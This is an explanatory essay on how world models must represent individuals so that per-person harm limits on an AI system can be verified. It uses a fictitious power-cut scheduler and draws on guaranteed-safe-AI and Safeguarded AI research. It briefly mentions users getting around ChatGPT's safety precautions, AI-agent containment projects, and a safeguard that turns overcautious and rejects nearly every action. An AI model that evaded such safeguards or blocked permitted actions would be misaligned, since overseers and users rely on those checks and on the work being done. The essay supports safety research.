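# Representing individuals in world models so that per-person harm bounds can be checked

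## What a per-person harm bound is and what it takes to check one

A per-person harm bound is a limit on each person's probability of suffering a specified harm within a specified period. It requires p_i ≤ ε for every person i, where p_i is that person's probability of suffering the harm and ε is a small number fixed in advance.

A per-person bound differs from the more familiar aggregate bound, which limits the expected number of victims, the sum of all the p_i. Suppose an aggregate bound caps the expected number of victims at 100 a year in a population of 10 million. An even-handed policy might give each person an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, while a lopsided policy might put 9,999,900 people at no risk and be certain to kill the other 100. Both meet the cap. Under a per-person limit of 1 in 100,000, the even-handed policy passes, but the lopsided one exceeds the limit by a factor of 100,000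 for each of its victims. An automated system that minimises the total ranks the two policies equally, and would choose the lopsided one if it killed 99 people instead of 100.

If nobody's risk exceeds ε, the expected number of victims among N people cannot exceed N × ε, which here is 100. The converse does not hold. Without further information, a cap on the expected total guarantees the per-person bound only if the cap is no higher than ε itself, and hardly any real activity could keep its total to one hundred-thousandth of a victim a year across the whole population.

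### Rolling power cuts for 10 million people

The following case is fictitious, numbers included. An AI system schedules rolling power cuts (planned disconnections that move from district to district when supply falls short of demand) for a region of 10 million people. The grid operator used to follow a rotation rule that took the districts in a fixed order. That rule is the baseline, meaning the course of events against which one measures a person's harm. A resident's yearly risk of serious harm from all causes, road accidents and heart attacks included, is 1% on average. The operator promises that the new scheduler adds no more than ε = 1 in 100,000 to anybody's yearly risk. ("Adds" has more than one precise reading, and the readings can come apart.)

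So about 100,000 residents suffer serious harm in an ordinary year, and the promise allows at most 100 more on average. For a resident at average risk, that is an increase from 1% to 1.001%. Counting casualties will not show whether the operator has kept its promise, because chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 300 in either direction, even if the residents' misfortunes were independent. The operator therefore needs a model before the scheduler goes live.

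The model is hard to build, partly because some residents depend on powered medical devices. A two-hour power cut is an inconvenience in most flats, but it may kill someone whose home ventilator has a ninety-minute battery. Suppose that 50 such people each face an added risk of 1% a year, which adds up to half an expected victim a year. The average added risk across the region is then 5 in 100 million, 200 times smaller than ε, even though the risk to each of the 50 is 1,000 times larger than ε.

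The scheduler switches districts on and off, but people also move between districts, so keeping each district within the permitted yearly risk does not guarantee that every person stays within it. If one district has all its dangerous cuts in winter and another has all of them in summer, each at exactly the permitted risk, someone who moves from the first to the second in spring is exposed to both sets of cuts and has a risk of about 2 in 100,000 for the year, twice the limit.

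Residents also share a grid, so load that the scheduler spares in one district it must shed in another, and nobody can work out one resident's risk in isolation. Sharing a grid can also make safeguards fail together. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) states that two safeguards that each fail at a rate of at most 1 in n fail together at a rate of at most 1 in n², provided that the failures are independent. If a ventilator's battery and a nearby clinic each let a patient down one time in a thousand, independence would put the joint failure at one in a million. That figure no longer holds when a long regional outage drains the battery and blacks out the clinic on the same night. A per-person limit also doesn't distinguish harms that are spread out from harms that happen all at once. A schedule whose only added danger is a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a blackout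 that seriously harms every resident meets the limit exactly, so anyone worried about disasters will want a second limit as well.

### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues make the remark about safeguards in passing. Their main aim is for AI systems in safety-critical roles to carry a quantitative guarantee, as aircraft and nuclear plants do, and they doubt that testing alone can supply one. They note, for example, that ChatGPT's developer evaluated it over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the world's state changes in response to an AI system's actions. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the world model's variables. A *verifier*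 is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

Under their definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible.

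An appendix to the paper gives each component a formal type. A is the set of actions, S the set of world states and O the set of observations. Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, and 𝒫(X) is the set of subsets of X. Π is the set of policies and M the set of world models.

| Object | Type | In words | In the power-cut case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | (O × A)* × O → Δ(A) | From the observations and actions so far to a distribution over the next action | The scheduler: from meter readings and past cuts to the next cut |
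| World model m | S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)) | From a state and an action to a set of distributions over the next observation and state | The grid, the weather and the residents |
| Specification ψ | Π × M → [0, 1] | From a policy and a model to a number between 0 and 1 | The largest added yearly risk that any resident runs |
| Verifier V_ψ | Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]) | From a policy and a model to a set of values for that number, computed or estimated | A calculation that places the largest added risk between 0 and, say, 4 in a million |

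The package ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩ is a guaranteed safe AI system if the verifier's output V_ψ(π, m) lies in some permissible set. For the operator's promise, an output is permissible if it lies entirely between 0 and ε.

The world model returns a *set* of probability distributions. An ordinary probabilistic model returns only one, which might give a transformer a 2% chance of failing tonight. A set can express that the chance is somewhere between 1% and 3% and that nobody knows where. Uncertainty that fits into one distribution is called Bayesian, and ignorance of the odds themselves is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. A modeller can also use a set of distributions to leave human behaviour partly unspecified. For a safety limit, the natural policy is to take the worst case, so ψ is the largest added risk over all residents and all the distributions the model admits. If a ventilator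 user is within the limit at a failure probability of 1% but outside it at 3%, the schedule fails the check.

A *probability bound* is a number that a probability does not exceed, whereas an estimate may be above or below the true value. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a bound holds when the bound fails in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Verifiers are sound from level 9, where the true probability is never above the value that the verifier establishes. They regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong. Level 8 is a form of testing with a formula for how much of the state space remains untested.

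A sound verifier never certifies a schedule that exceeds the limit in the model, but it may fail to certify one that meets it. Suppose the largest added risk in the model is 8 in a million, which is within the limit, but the verifier can only establish that it is below 30 in a million. The operator gets no certificate because the verifier can't rule out a risk above the limit. A verifier that never certified anything would also be sound, so the bounds must be tight enough to be useful.

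Soundness is also relative to the model, which matters a great deal at risks this small. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most η at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − η)^n. For the power cuts, with one step per day, a daily error rate of one in a million adds up to about 1 in 2,700 over a year, some 36 times the entire allowance of 1 in 100,000. Staying within the allowance would require a daily rate below about 1 in 36 million, and that leaves no room for harm from the cuts themselves. The calculation is pessimistic because it treats every model error as a harm to the same resident. But it explains the preference for cautious models, whose sets of distributions are wide enough that reality seldom falls outside them.

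### What the model must contain

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to describe the world's state only "at a level of granularity that is sufficient for expressing the safety specifications". They note that a more abstract state can make verification easier but loses some accuracy.

In a per-person limit, H_i is an event in the life of person i. Suppose the model's state consists of hourly demand, the number of disconnected homes and the number of casualties so far. No combination of these variables identifies person i, so the statement "p_i ≤ ε" cannot be expressed in the model and is neither true nor false there. The state has to represent person i and include enough information about them to determine whether H_i has happened.

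Checking a harm bound for each of 10 million residents does not necessarily require a computer to simulate 10 million lives. A model of totals might support a conclusion about each resident if it is combined with an argument that the residents are interchangeable. But that argument is about individuals, and it fails for a ventilator user, who is not interchangeable with the neighbours.

Checking the operator's promise therefore requires five things. The first is identities, meaning labels that keep referring to the same people throughout the year, even if they move. The second is recorded facts about each person, such as whether a device at home runs on mains power and how long its battery lasts. The third is a baseline for each person, which here is an account of what would have happened to that resident under the old rotation rule. The fourth is a method, either proof or statistical sampling,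 that covers all 10 million residents without checking them one at a time. The fifth is a comparison with real data, because even a valid proof doesn't protect people if the risks it considers don't match the real ones.

### Where the work stands

Proof methods are advancing much faster than the rest of what is needed to check a per-person harm bound. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still judged that quantitative and formal verification could not give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. Sixteen months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years. This is a large advance, but it is limited to verifying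 code. A program's own text supplies most of what a proof about it has to mention, and nobody has a comparable text for the residents of a region.

Model size is a further obstacle. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) points out that methods for constructing a provably correct controller need an explicit, finite model of the environment and have to explore all of its states. A model with a single yes-or-no variable for each of 10 million residents has 2^10,000,000 states, a number about three million digits long. Delgrange proposes that agents learn compact models with a running measure of their own error, but this is still a research agenda.

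Safeguarded AI, the programme that came closest to the power-cut case, has since shifted its focus. It is a £59m programme backed by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), lists balancing electricity grids among the possible demonstrations. The thesis also includes a sample specification that caps at 1 in 10,000 the probability that the AI controller harms anyone who would have escaped harm had the controller done nothing. Applied over a year to 10 million residents, this cap would mean that nobody comes to such harm in 9,999 years out of 10,000, whereas the power-cut promise allows up to 100 expected victims every year. But for any given resident, the cap would guarantee only that their risk is at most 1 in 10,000, which is ten times ε.

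ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced a change of direction for the programme. ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because Dalrymple now expected general AI models to acquire many of the same capabilities by default. It later dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment such as a grid, but let the first-phase projects finish. The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes an open-source toolkit for mathematical assurance that fleets of AI agents can use, with cybersecurity as the first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, £22m now goes to eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to the code on Android devices.

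ARIA's shift to cybersecurity seems to postpone the modelling of people. ARIA cites the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyber defence and the quicker feedback that information technology offers, and does not mention any failure to model people. Ammann keeps the idea of a specification that caps the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, and names energy dispatch and epidemiology among the possible later applications. Work on languages for writing such models also continues. But verifying code does not require modelling people, so the cybersecurity projects are unlikely to settle how a model should identify people, what it should record about them or which baseline each should have. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

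## Writing the bound as a formula

A verifier cannot check the operator's promise until somebody turns it into an inequality, and more than one inequality looks like a fair translation. Let H_i be the event that the power cuts seriously harm resident i during the year. (What counts as harm from the cuts depends on the baseline, which can stay open here.) The candidates are these:

| Bound | Formula | In words |
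|---|---|---|
| Per-person | p_i ≤ ε for every i | No resident runs a risk above ε |
| Any-person | P(H_1 or H_2 or … or H_N) ≤ ε | The chance that the year has any victim at all is at most ε |
| Aggregate | p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N ≤ c | The expected number of victims is at most c |
| Robust version of any of these | The same inequality under every distribution in a set 𝒬 | The promise holds whichever of the admitted world models is right |

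Dalrymple and colleagues mention a specification format that fits all of these bounds. It is a list of linear inequalities on reachability probabilities, joined by "and". A reachability probability is the chance that the world ever enters a given kind of state. The per-person bound is 10 million short inequalities, and the aggregate bound is a single inequality with 10 million terms.

### Which bound implies which

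The any-person bound implies the per-person bound. Whenever H_i happens, at least one harm event happens, so p_i cannot exceed the probability that at least one happens. If that probability is at most ε, then every p_i is also at most ε.

An aggregate bound with c = ε is stricter still. By the union bound, the probability that at least one person is harmed is at most the sum of the individual probabilities p_i, because a year with three victims counts three times toward the sum but only once toward that probability. So if the sum is at most ε, the probability that anyone is harmed is also at most ε, and so is every p_i.

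A per-person bound of ε implies only a bound of Nε on the probability that anyone is harmed, which is N times weaker. Adding the N inequalities p_i ≤ ε gives a ceiling of Nε = 100 expected victims. This holds whether or not the risks are independent, and the ceiling can't be lowered because everyone's risk may equal ε. As an upper limit on the any-person probability, 100 is useless, since no probability exceeds 1. The true value can be very close to 1. If all 10 million residents face independent risks of 1 in 100,000, the probability of a year without a victim is about e^−100, or 4 in 10^44.

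A cap c on the sum implies p_i ≤ c, because the other terms cannot be negative. It implies no tighter bound, because a policy may put all of c on one person. Once c reaches 1, the cap alone doesn't limit any individual's risk, so a cap of 100 allows the lopsided policy, under which 100 people are certain to be harmed. The cap would have to be 10 million times lower to guarantee the operator's promise by itself.

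Power engineers face the same choice with chance constraints, which are conditions that a plan must satisfy with a stated probability. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (2025) contrasts separate constraints with a joint constraint, which requires all the conditions to hold at once, and describes the joint form as clearly stronger at the same probability. A common way to enforce the joint form, set out in *Event Constrained Programming* (2025), is to divide the permitted failure probability among the separate constraints, usually equally. This method uses the union bound again, and it tends to be quite conservative in practice even with the best possible division. For example, dividing an any-person limit of 1 in 100,000 equally among 10 million residents would allow each resident a risk of 1 in a trillion. A schedule whose only danger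 is a 1-in-100,000 chance of a blackout that harms everybody would meet the any-person limit exactly but exceed each resident's share by a factor of 10 million.

All these implications hold under each distribution separately, so they also hold for the robust versions. But adding residents' worst-case risks can overstate the worst-case expected number of victims. Suppose nobody knows whether a weak transformer is in the east or the west of the region, each with 5 million residents. Under one distribution, everyone in the east has a risk of 1 in 100,000 and everyone in the west has none. Under the other, the risks are reversed. Each resident's worst-case risk is 1 in 100,000, so adding these risks gives 100 expected victims, but the expected number is only 50 under either distribution. The per-person bound avoids this problem because a verifier can use the worst distribution for each resident,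 and the largest risk it finds is exactly the quantity the specification limits.

### A risk beforehand or a harm afterwards

Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, imagine one unit of harm that must fall on one of 100 people. A policymaker can assign it to Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, add David as a third candidate, or hold a lottery among all 100. The total expected harm is one unit in every case, but most people find it troubling to single out Bob. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use the same contrast between one certain victim and a 1/n risk for everyone to argue that expected harm alone is a poor guide. Only the lottery among all 100 keeps each person's risk within a 1% limit.

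Yet after the lottery somebody has suffered the harm, just as Bob would have. Keeney and Winkler's *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) separates *ex ante* equity, which concerns the process that distributes the risks, from *ex post* equity, which concerns the eventual deaths. The p_i are ex ante quantities. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), democratic societies usually hold to equal treatment ex post but make exceptions, notably for randomised experiments.

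An ex ante limit must also specify the date on which risk is assessed. Suppose the scheduler draws 100 names at random on 2 January and cuts the power to their ventilators. On 1 January everybody's risk was exactly 1 in 100,000, so the schedule meets the limit, but by the evening of 2 January 100 people face near-certain death. The operator can rule this out by applying the limit at each decision, using probabilities that account for all the information available to the scheduler at that point. A resident whose battery has already failed is in danger whatever the scheduler does next, so this version of the limit can cover only the risk that the next decision adds.

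The p_i also don't show whether several people would be harmed at once. Keeney argued in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for equitable risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. A reply, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), compared the certain loss of one life among N people, with the victim not yet known, to an independent risk of 1/N for each person. Both options give every person a risk of 1/N, so no per-person limit can distinguish them. But the independent risks kill nobody in about 37% of cases and two or more people in about 26%. Most respondents leaned towards the certain loss.

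*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that spreading risk evenly makes the total number of deaths harder to predict when nobody knows how the individual deaths depend on one another. If one of two people is sure to die and the other is safe, the number of deaths is exactly one. If each has a 50% risk, it might always be one, or it might be none half the time and two the other half. In general, with the expected total fixed, making the risks more even is equivalent to enlarging the set of possible distributions of the total. For the power cuts, the policy with 100 certain victims has 100 victims every year. The policy that spreads the risk evenly might also have 100 every year, or it might harm all 10 million residents once in 100,000 years and none in other years. The per-person limit still bounds the probability of a disaster. The chance of k or more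 victims in a year is at most Nε/k, so the chance of 10,000 or more is at most 1%.

Viscusi, in *Risk Equity*, objects to limits on individual risk altogether. He regards the worry that hypothetical individual risks might be too great as a rationale for inefficient policies, and argues that equalising the cost per life saved would save more lives. The limit does ignore the total number of expected victims. It would reject a schedule with one expected victim a year if a single resident's risk were 2 in 100,000, but accept one with 90 if every resident's risk were within ε. The operator can still pursue both aims by having the scheduler minimise the sum of the p_i among the schedules that keep every p_i within ε. The operator can then calculate how many more victims to expect than without the limit, and defend that number.

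### Why a penalty is not a limit

Beckers and colleagues look for a way to add up harms that distinguishes Bob's case from the lottery. One option, which they take from Heidari and colleagues, is to replace each p_i in the sum with a weighted value w(p_i), to reflect how people exaggerate small probabilities and play down large ones. This does not protect individuals. Heidari and colleagues calculate that for one unit of harm the weighted sum is smallest when two people share nearly all of the risk equally, a third bears a tiny part of it and everyone else bears none. They use this result to explain policies that people choose and state that it is not advice. A weighting function can also shrink small probabilities. To explain why people prefer driverless cars that drive at the speed limit, Beckers and colleagues use a function that sets a 1-in-2,000,000 risk of a fatal crash to zero. If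 a function did the same to a risk of 1 in 100,000, the weighted sum would be zero for a schedule with 100 expected victims.

Their other option is a collective utility model. It contains, besides a causal model and the probabilities, a list 𝒢 of groups that a policy should not single out, a margin β and a penalty α. The harm of a policy is

(sum of everybody's expected harm) + α, if the average harm in some group in 𝒢 exceeds the population average by more than β,

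and just the sum otherwise. Groups may be as small as one person, and the authors suggest listing, for instance, all sets of at most five people. (Single people would suffice, since a group's average can exceed a threshold only if some member's harm does.)

This comes close to a per-person bound, but it only ranks the available policies, so at least one always ranks highest, however harmful they all are. If α is large, any policy that singles out no listed group ranks above every policy that does. If all the available policies single somebody out, they all incur α, and the comparison depends only on the plain sums, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge. A limit would reject all of these policies, and the operator would have to find another schedule or admit that the promise cannot be kept. The penalty is also flat, so a policy that has already incurred it for one ventilator user incurs no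 further penalty for endangering 49 more, although their harm still counts in the sum. With a moderate α, a large enough saving elsewhere can outweigh the penalty for singling someone out.

The margin is also measured from the average, so if the cuts gave every resident an added risk of 1%, every group would pass. The choice of groups matters too. Suppose the 50 ventilator users each have an added risk of 1%, but 𝒢 lists only one group, the region's 100,000 users of powered medical devices. That group's average added risk is 5 in a million, which passes if β is 1 in 100,000. To express the operator's promise, the model would have to list each resident separately, measure harm against a fixed ε instead of the average, and rule out acting when no policy passes.

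### Scoring by the worst-treated citizen

In 2022, Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, proposed a stricter rule for a hypothetical "night watchman", an AI that only secures a baseline of safety for its citizens. It would score an outcome by how the worst-off citizen fares, counting violations of that citizen's boundaries (roughly, the body and whatever else separates a person from the world) and any shortfall in basic access to natural resources. A violation scores below zero and no violation scores zero, so gains to other people can never make up for the treatment of the worst-off citizen.

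Simplify the score s_i to −1 if person i comes to harm and 0 if not. Everything then depends on whether one takes the minimum before or after averaging over possible outcomes:

- E[min_i s_i] = −P(at least one H_i)
- min_i E[s_i] = −max_i p_i

Scoring each outcome and then averaging, as Dalrymple proposed, gives the any-person probability, while scoring each person's prospects gives the per-person probability. The value from the first method can never exceed the value from the second. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021) derives the same ordering from Jensen's inequality for policies that ration scarce supplies, where the minimum is taken over the share of each claimant's demand that the policy meets.

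The two versions can rank the same schedules in opposite orders. Suppose one schedule harms one randomly chosen resident every year, and the only danger in another is a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a blackout that harms all 10 million. The outcome-based score is −1 for the first schedule and −0.00001 for the blackout schedule, so it ranks the blackout schedule higher, even though that schedule has 100 times as many expected victims. The prospect-based score ranks the first schedule higher. For a regional grid, the prospect-based version seems much the better reading, and it is the one that matches the operator's promise.

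Either way the result is a score, which still needs a threshold to become a limit. Dalrymple later described aims that are closer to a limit. In the online dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he says his ultimate goal is to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation.

### From one harm event to 10 million

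A verifier seldom knows the right world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability of harm without that knowledge, for a single yes-or-no event H. The verifier starts with a countable list of theories about the world, including the true theory, to which it assigns some prior probability π* above zero. It updates the probabilities of all the theories from observations by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. (This α is a cut-off, unrelated to the penalty.) If α is less than δπ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is kept at every time step. Whenever it is kept, the true probability of harm is at most the highest probability that any kept theory assigns to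 H.

A per-person bound needs N events, one for each resident. With a single event H for the whole region, the bound being checked depends on how the designer defines H. If H means that at least one resident is harmed, the method checks an any-person bound. If H means that a randomly drawn resident is harmed, the method checks an average, which the risk to the 50 ventilator users barely affects.

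The same 1 − δ guarantee covers every H_i at once, because the proof that the true theory stays in the kept set does not involve harm. The verifier therefore does not need to divide δ among 10 million residents, as a union bound would require. For each resident, it takes the maximum probability of harm over the same kept theories. The maximum for a ventilator user may come from a theory that assumes weak batteries, while the maximum for a neighbour may come from one that assumes a heatwave. However, every theory must assign a probability to every H_i, so the world model must still represent individual people.

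Caution also grows with the number of residents. Suppose π* is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, so α must be below 1 in 100,000. A theory with a probability of 2 in 100,000 stays in the set, and if it gives one resident a 1% risk, the schedule fails. If the risk were averaged over theories, this theory would add only 2 in 10 million to that resident's risk. With 10 million residents, there are 10 million chances for some far-fetched theory to make the schedule fail. Bengio and colleagues observed overcaution even with one event, in a simulated game where an agent chooses among ten actions and too high a reward sets off an explosion. With α near zero, their safeguard rejected almost every action, and with a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of the riskiest ones.

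The size of δ also matters, because all 10 million bounds can fail together if the true theory drops out of the set. The method therefore guarantees only that each resident's risk is at most ε + δ, which is about 1,000 times the promised limit when δ is 1%.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also works with a single event H, but it bounds the increase in the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), relative to a policy of always abstaining. With N events, using the same log-odds limit for everybody would allow frail residents much larger added risks than healthy ones. Adding 1 in 100,000 to a resident's risk raises the log-odds by about 0.001 if the risk was 1%, and by about 2.4 if it was 1 in a million.

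### Window, severity and who counts as everyone

A limit on each decision can still allow a much higher risk over a year. Bengio and colleagues note that a 10% risk of death per action comes to about 93% over 25 actions. A scheduler that decides every hour makes 8,760 decisions a year, so dividing a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 equally among them would allow each a risk of about 1 in a billion. A limit per calendar year would let the scheduler expose a resident to a full year's allowed risk in December and again in January. A limit on every 12-month period prevents this. Over 80 years, a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year adds up to about 1 in 1,250.

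H_i also needs a threshold of severity, and pressure to save money gives a scheduler an incentive to cause harms just below that threshold. One commenter on the boundaries dialogue asked how much of which toxin one person may feed another before it counts as a violation, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide. Beckers and colleagues avoid a threshold by measuring harm as a loss of utility. But a limit on expected loss treats a 1-in-100,000 risk of death as equal to a 1% risk of an injury one-thousandth as bad. An operator who doesn't want to treat these risks as equal can set a separate limit for each level of severity.

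If "everyone" means the people on a list, the formula is N inequalities, and babies and newcomers have no protection until somebody adds them. (The same commenter asked when a baby, or a fetus, gets a boundary of its own.) If "everyone" includes future arrivals, the formula has to limit the probability of harm *given* that the person arrives. Otherwise the limit is met for a visitor with a 1-in-100,000 chance of ever coming to the region, even if the cuts are certain to kill every such visitor on arrival.

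The widest reading covers any possible person. The limit then applies to every combination of address, device and battery life, whether or not anyone has it, much as launch-safety rules consider whoever might stand in the worst place. The operator no longer needs a list of names, and newcomers are protected from the first day. But Viscusi's complaint about hypothetical risks is strongest here, because somebody can always imagine a resident with a ten-minute battery and no neighbours, and no schedule with power cuts would pass. The operator therefore has to state which combinations count, for instance every device on the market with a battery that meets its rated life. A resident whose battery has worn out is then not covered.

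## Keeping track of the same person over time

Risk adds up over decisions, so a resident who goes through 50 power cuts in a year, each adding a risk of 1 in a million, can accumulate a risk of 5 in 100,000, five times the limit. Per-decision limits are still tempting because they are easy to write. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate a safety specification with an AI system that never takes any action that may plausibly harm a human, which limits each action separately.

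How strict would a limit on each cut have to be? Let r(i, t) be the probability that the cut at time t harms resident i, given everything that has happened so far. (It is zero if the cut doesn't affect that resident.) H_i happens only if at least one of the year's cuts harms resident i, so by the union bound

p_i ≤ E[r(i, 1) + r(i, 2) + …].

If nobody can go through more than K cuts in a year, and no cut carries a risk above r, then nobody's total risk for the year exceeds K × r. An operator that does not track who has gone through which cuts therefore has to keep r at or below ε/K. With K = 50 the cap is 2 in 10 million, so the scheduler would have to make each cut five times safer, for example by shortening it. The same cap applies to cuts affecting residents who have only two a year, even though those residents would never use more than 4% of their allowance.

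An operator that tracks each resident can instead cut off resident i only if the running total of i's risk, including the new cut, stays within ε. At a risk of 1 in a million per cut, every resident can have up to ten cuts. Because the total never exceeds ε, its expected value doesn't either, so p_i ≤ ε. This holds even if the scheduler chooses each cut based on the earlier ones.

### Which models can hold a running total

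| Representation | What the model stores | Can it express person i's total over the year? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | A state for each name on the list | Yes, for everyone on the list |
| Open-universe program | An uncertain number of people, each with a state over time | Yes for named people; for unknown people, only in statements about everybody |
| Intensity function | The expected number of people per place at each time | No, unless the total is part of each person's state |
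| Labelled sets | The people present at each time, each with a label | Yes, for each label |

In *BLOG* (2005), Milch, Marthi and colleagues introduced a language of the same name for writing probability models. The language covers the first two rows. Li and Russell's *The BLOG Language Reference* (2013) gives the line `distinct Person P[100]`, which declares a fixed list of 100 people. Each name refers to the same person in every possible world, meaning every complete course of events the model allows, so the running total of P[17] at the end of the year is an ordinary variable.

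A fixed list assumes that different names refer to different people and that everyone is on the list. Stuart Russell sets out both assumptions in *Unifying Logic and Probability*. Suppose a database records Bill as the father of William and Junior. Under these assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. Without them, he may have only one, if William and Junior are the same person, or he may have more than two. A list of residents can fail in the same ways, because a woman may appear under both her maiden and married names, and a baby born after the list was made does not appear.

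BLOG can also leave the number of people open. The statement `#Person ~ Poisson(10.0)` makes it random with an average of ten. Each generated object carries a record of its origin, such as "the third house in the second region", which distinguishes it from the others. Within each possible world, a person persists from one time step to the next, so the model can define a running total for everyone who exists there. BLOG also has a "for all" operator, which can express the statement "for every person x, the total of x is at most ε". If this statement is true in every possible world, the bound covers newcomers too.

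The probability that "for every person x, x is unharmed" is one minus the any-person probability, which is a poor guide to p_i. To query p_i directly, the modeller needs a name that refers to the same person in every world, and unknown people have none. *Nonparametric Bayesian Logic* (2012) points out that no query in BLOG can address one specific unknown object. A sensible model would therefore name the known residents and make general statements about the rest. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) similarly applies general rules to all the known names plus a few generic ones. Open universes need a lot of computation, though. Russell's toy model of burglar alarms, with at most three regions and four houses in each, already has 317,680,374 possible worlds, and he describes general-purpose inference in open-universe languages as too slow for most real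 applications.

Engineers who track aircraft by radar often start with no names at all. Vo, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Multi-Object Estimation via Labeled Random Finite Set*, describe two ways of representing what is out there. An intensity function v_t(x) gives the density of objects in state x at time t, and its integral over a region is the expected number of objects there. Applied to residents, x could be an address and a type of medical device. If r_t(x) is the risk that a cut at time t poses to someone in state x, the expected number of harms over the year is

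Σ_t ∫ r_t(x) v_t(x) dx.

This is at least the expected number of victims, so an intensity function is enough to check an aggregate bound, but not a per-person bound. For example, suppose two flats have one resident each, and there is a cut in the first flat in January and in the second in July. Each resident has one cut if both stay put, but if they swap flats in spring, one has two cuts and the other has none. In both cases, the intensity is one person per flat throughout. Even an exact hourly record of which flats are occupied would not distinguish the two histories.

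The alternative is a labelled random finite set, in which every object carries a label, usually its time of birth plus an index for objects born at the same moment. Grouping the states by label gives each object's history. The intensity becomes v_t(x, ℓ), and putting it into the formula above gives an upper bound on the risk to person ℓ alone. Adding these bounds over all labels recovers the aggregate figure. Vo and colleagues report that one filter of this kind can handle over a million trajectories, about a tenth of what the region would need. *Trajectory PHD and CPHD filters* (2018) uses whole trajectories as the basic objects instead of labels, because standard intensity filters cannot provide tracks in a mathematically rigorous way.

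A modeller can also make the running total part of x. The intensity function then counts people by place and accumulated risk, and if the expected number of people above ε is zero, nobody is above it. This works in a simulation, where the program keeps each person's total when they move. With real records, somebody still has to link the person's old address to the new one.

### Births, house moves and electricity meters

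The model must give each newborn a new label and never reuse a dead resident's label, since a baby who received it would start with the dead resident's total. A resident who works abroad from March to September must get their old label back on return, or the scheduler will grant them a second allowance. Vo and colleagues allow for this by letting a trajectory have gaps. If the limit applies to every 12-month period, the model must also store the date of each cut so that it can remove old cuts from the total.

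When a person moves house, their address changes but their label stays the same. This is difficult for a grid operator to handle because its own data describe meters, not people. As with the two districts whose cuts fall in different seasons, two meters can each stay within the allowance of ten cuts while a tenant who moves from one to the other exceeds it. Conversely, if two successive tenants of a flat have six cuts each, the meter records 12 although neither tenant is over the limit. A meter also misses any cut that affects a resident at work or at a relative's house.

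### Split and merged records

To follow people from one address to another, the operator has to decide which records belong to the same person. If one person's record is split in two, each half may be within ε while the person is at 2ε. The check is then unsound, because it passes when the bound fails. If nobody has more than m records, limiting each record to ε/m restores soundness, with the same kind of drawback as the cap on each cut. Splitting can be extreme. Russell recalls that in 2002 the citation database CiteSeer listed over 120 distinct books by him and Peter Norvig.

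Merging two people into one record adds their totals together, which usually overstates the risk to each, so the scheduler spares them unnecessarily. But the merged record may keep only one person's medical details and omit, for example, that the other uses a ventilator. If one of the two dies, the operator may close the record and stop protecting the other.

Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, measured how often record linkage joins different people and how often it fails to join records of the same person. They took 166,406 admissions from a children's intensive care registry with carefully checked identities and applied the algorithm that links hospital records in England. The algorithm requires sex and date of birth to agree, along with either the patient's National Health Service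 (NHS) number or, under certain conditions, the postcode. It produced 176 false matches among 77,810 true non-matches (0.2%) and missed 3,609 of 88,596 true matches (4.1%), so it underestimated the readmission rate by 3.8%. The designers wanted to keep false matches rare, which may suit medical files, but for a harm bound it is more important to avoid missed matches.

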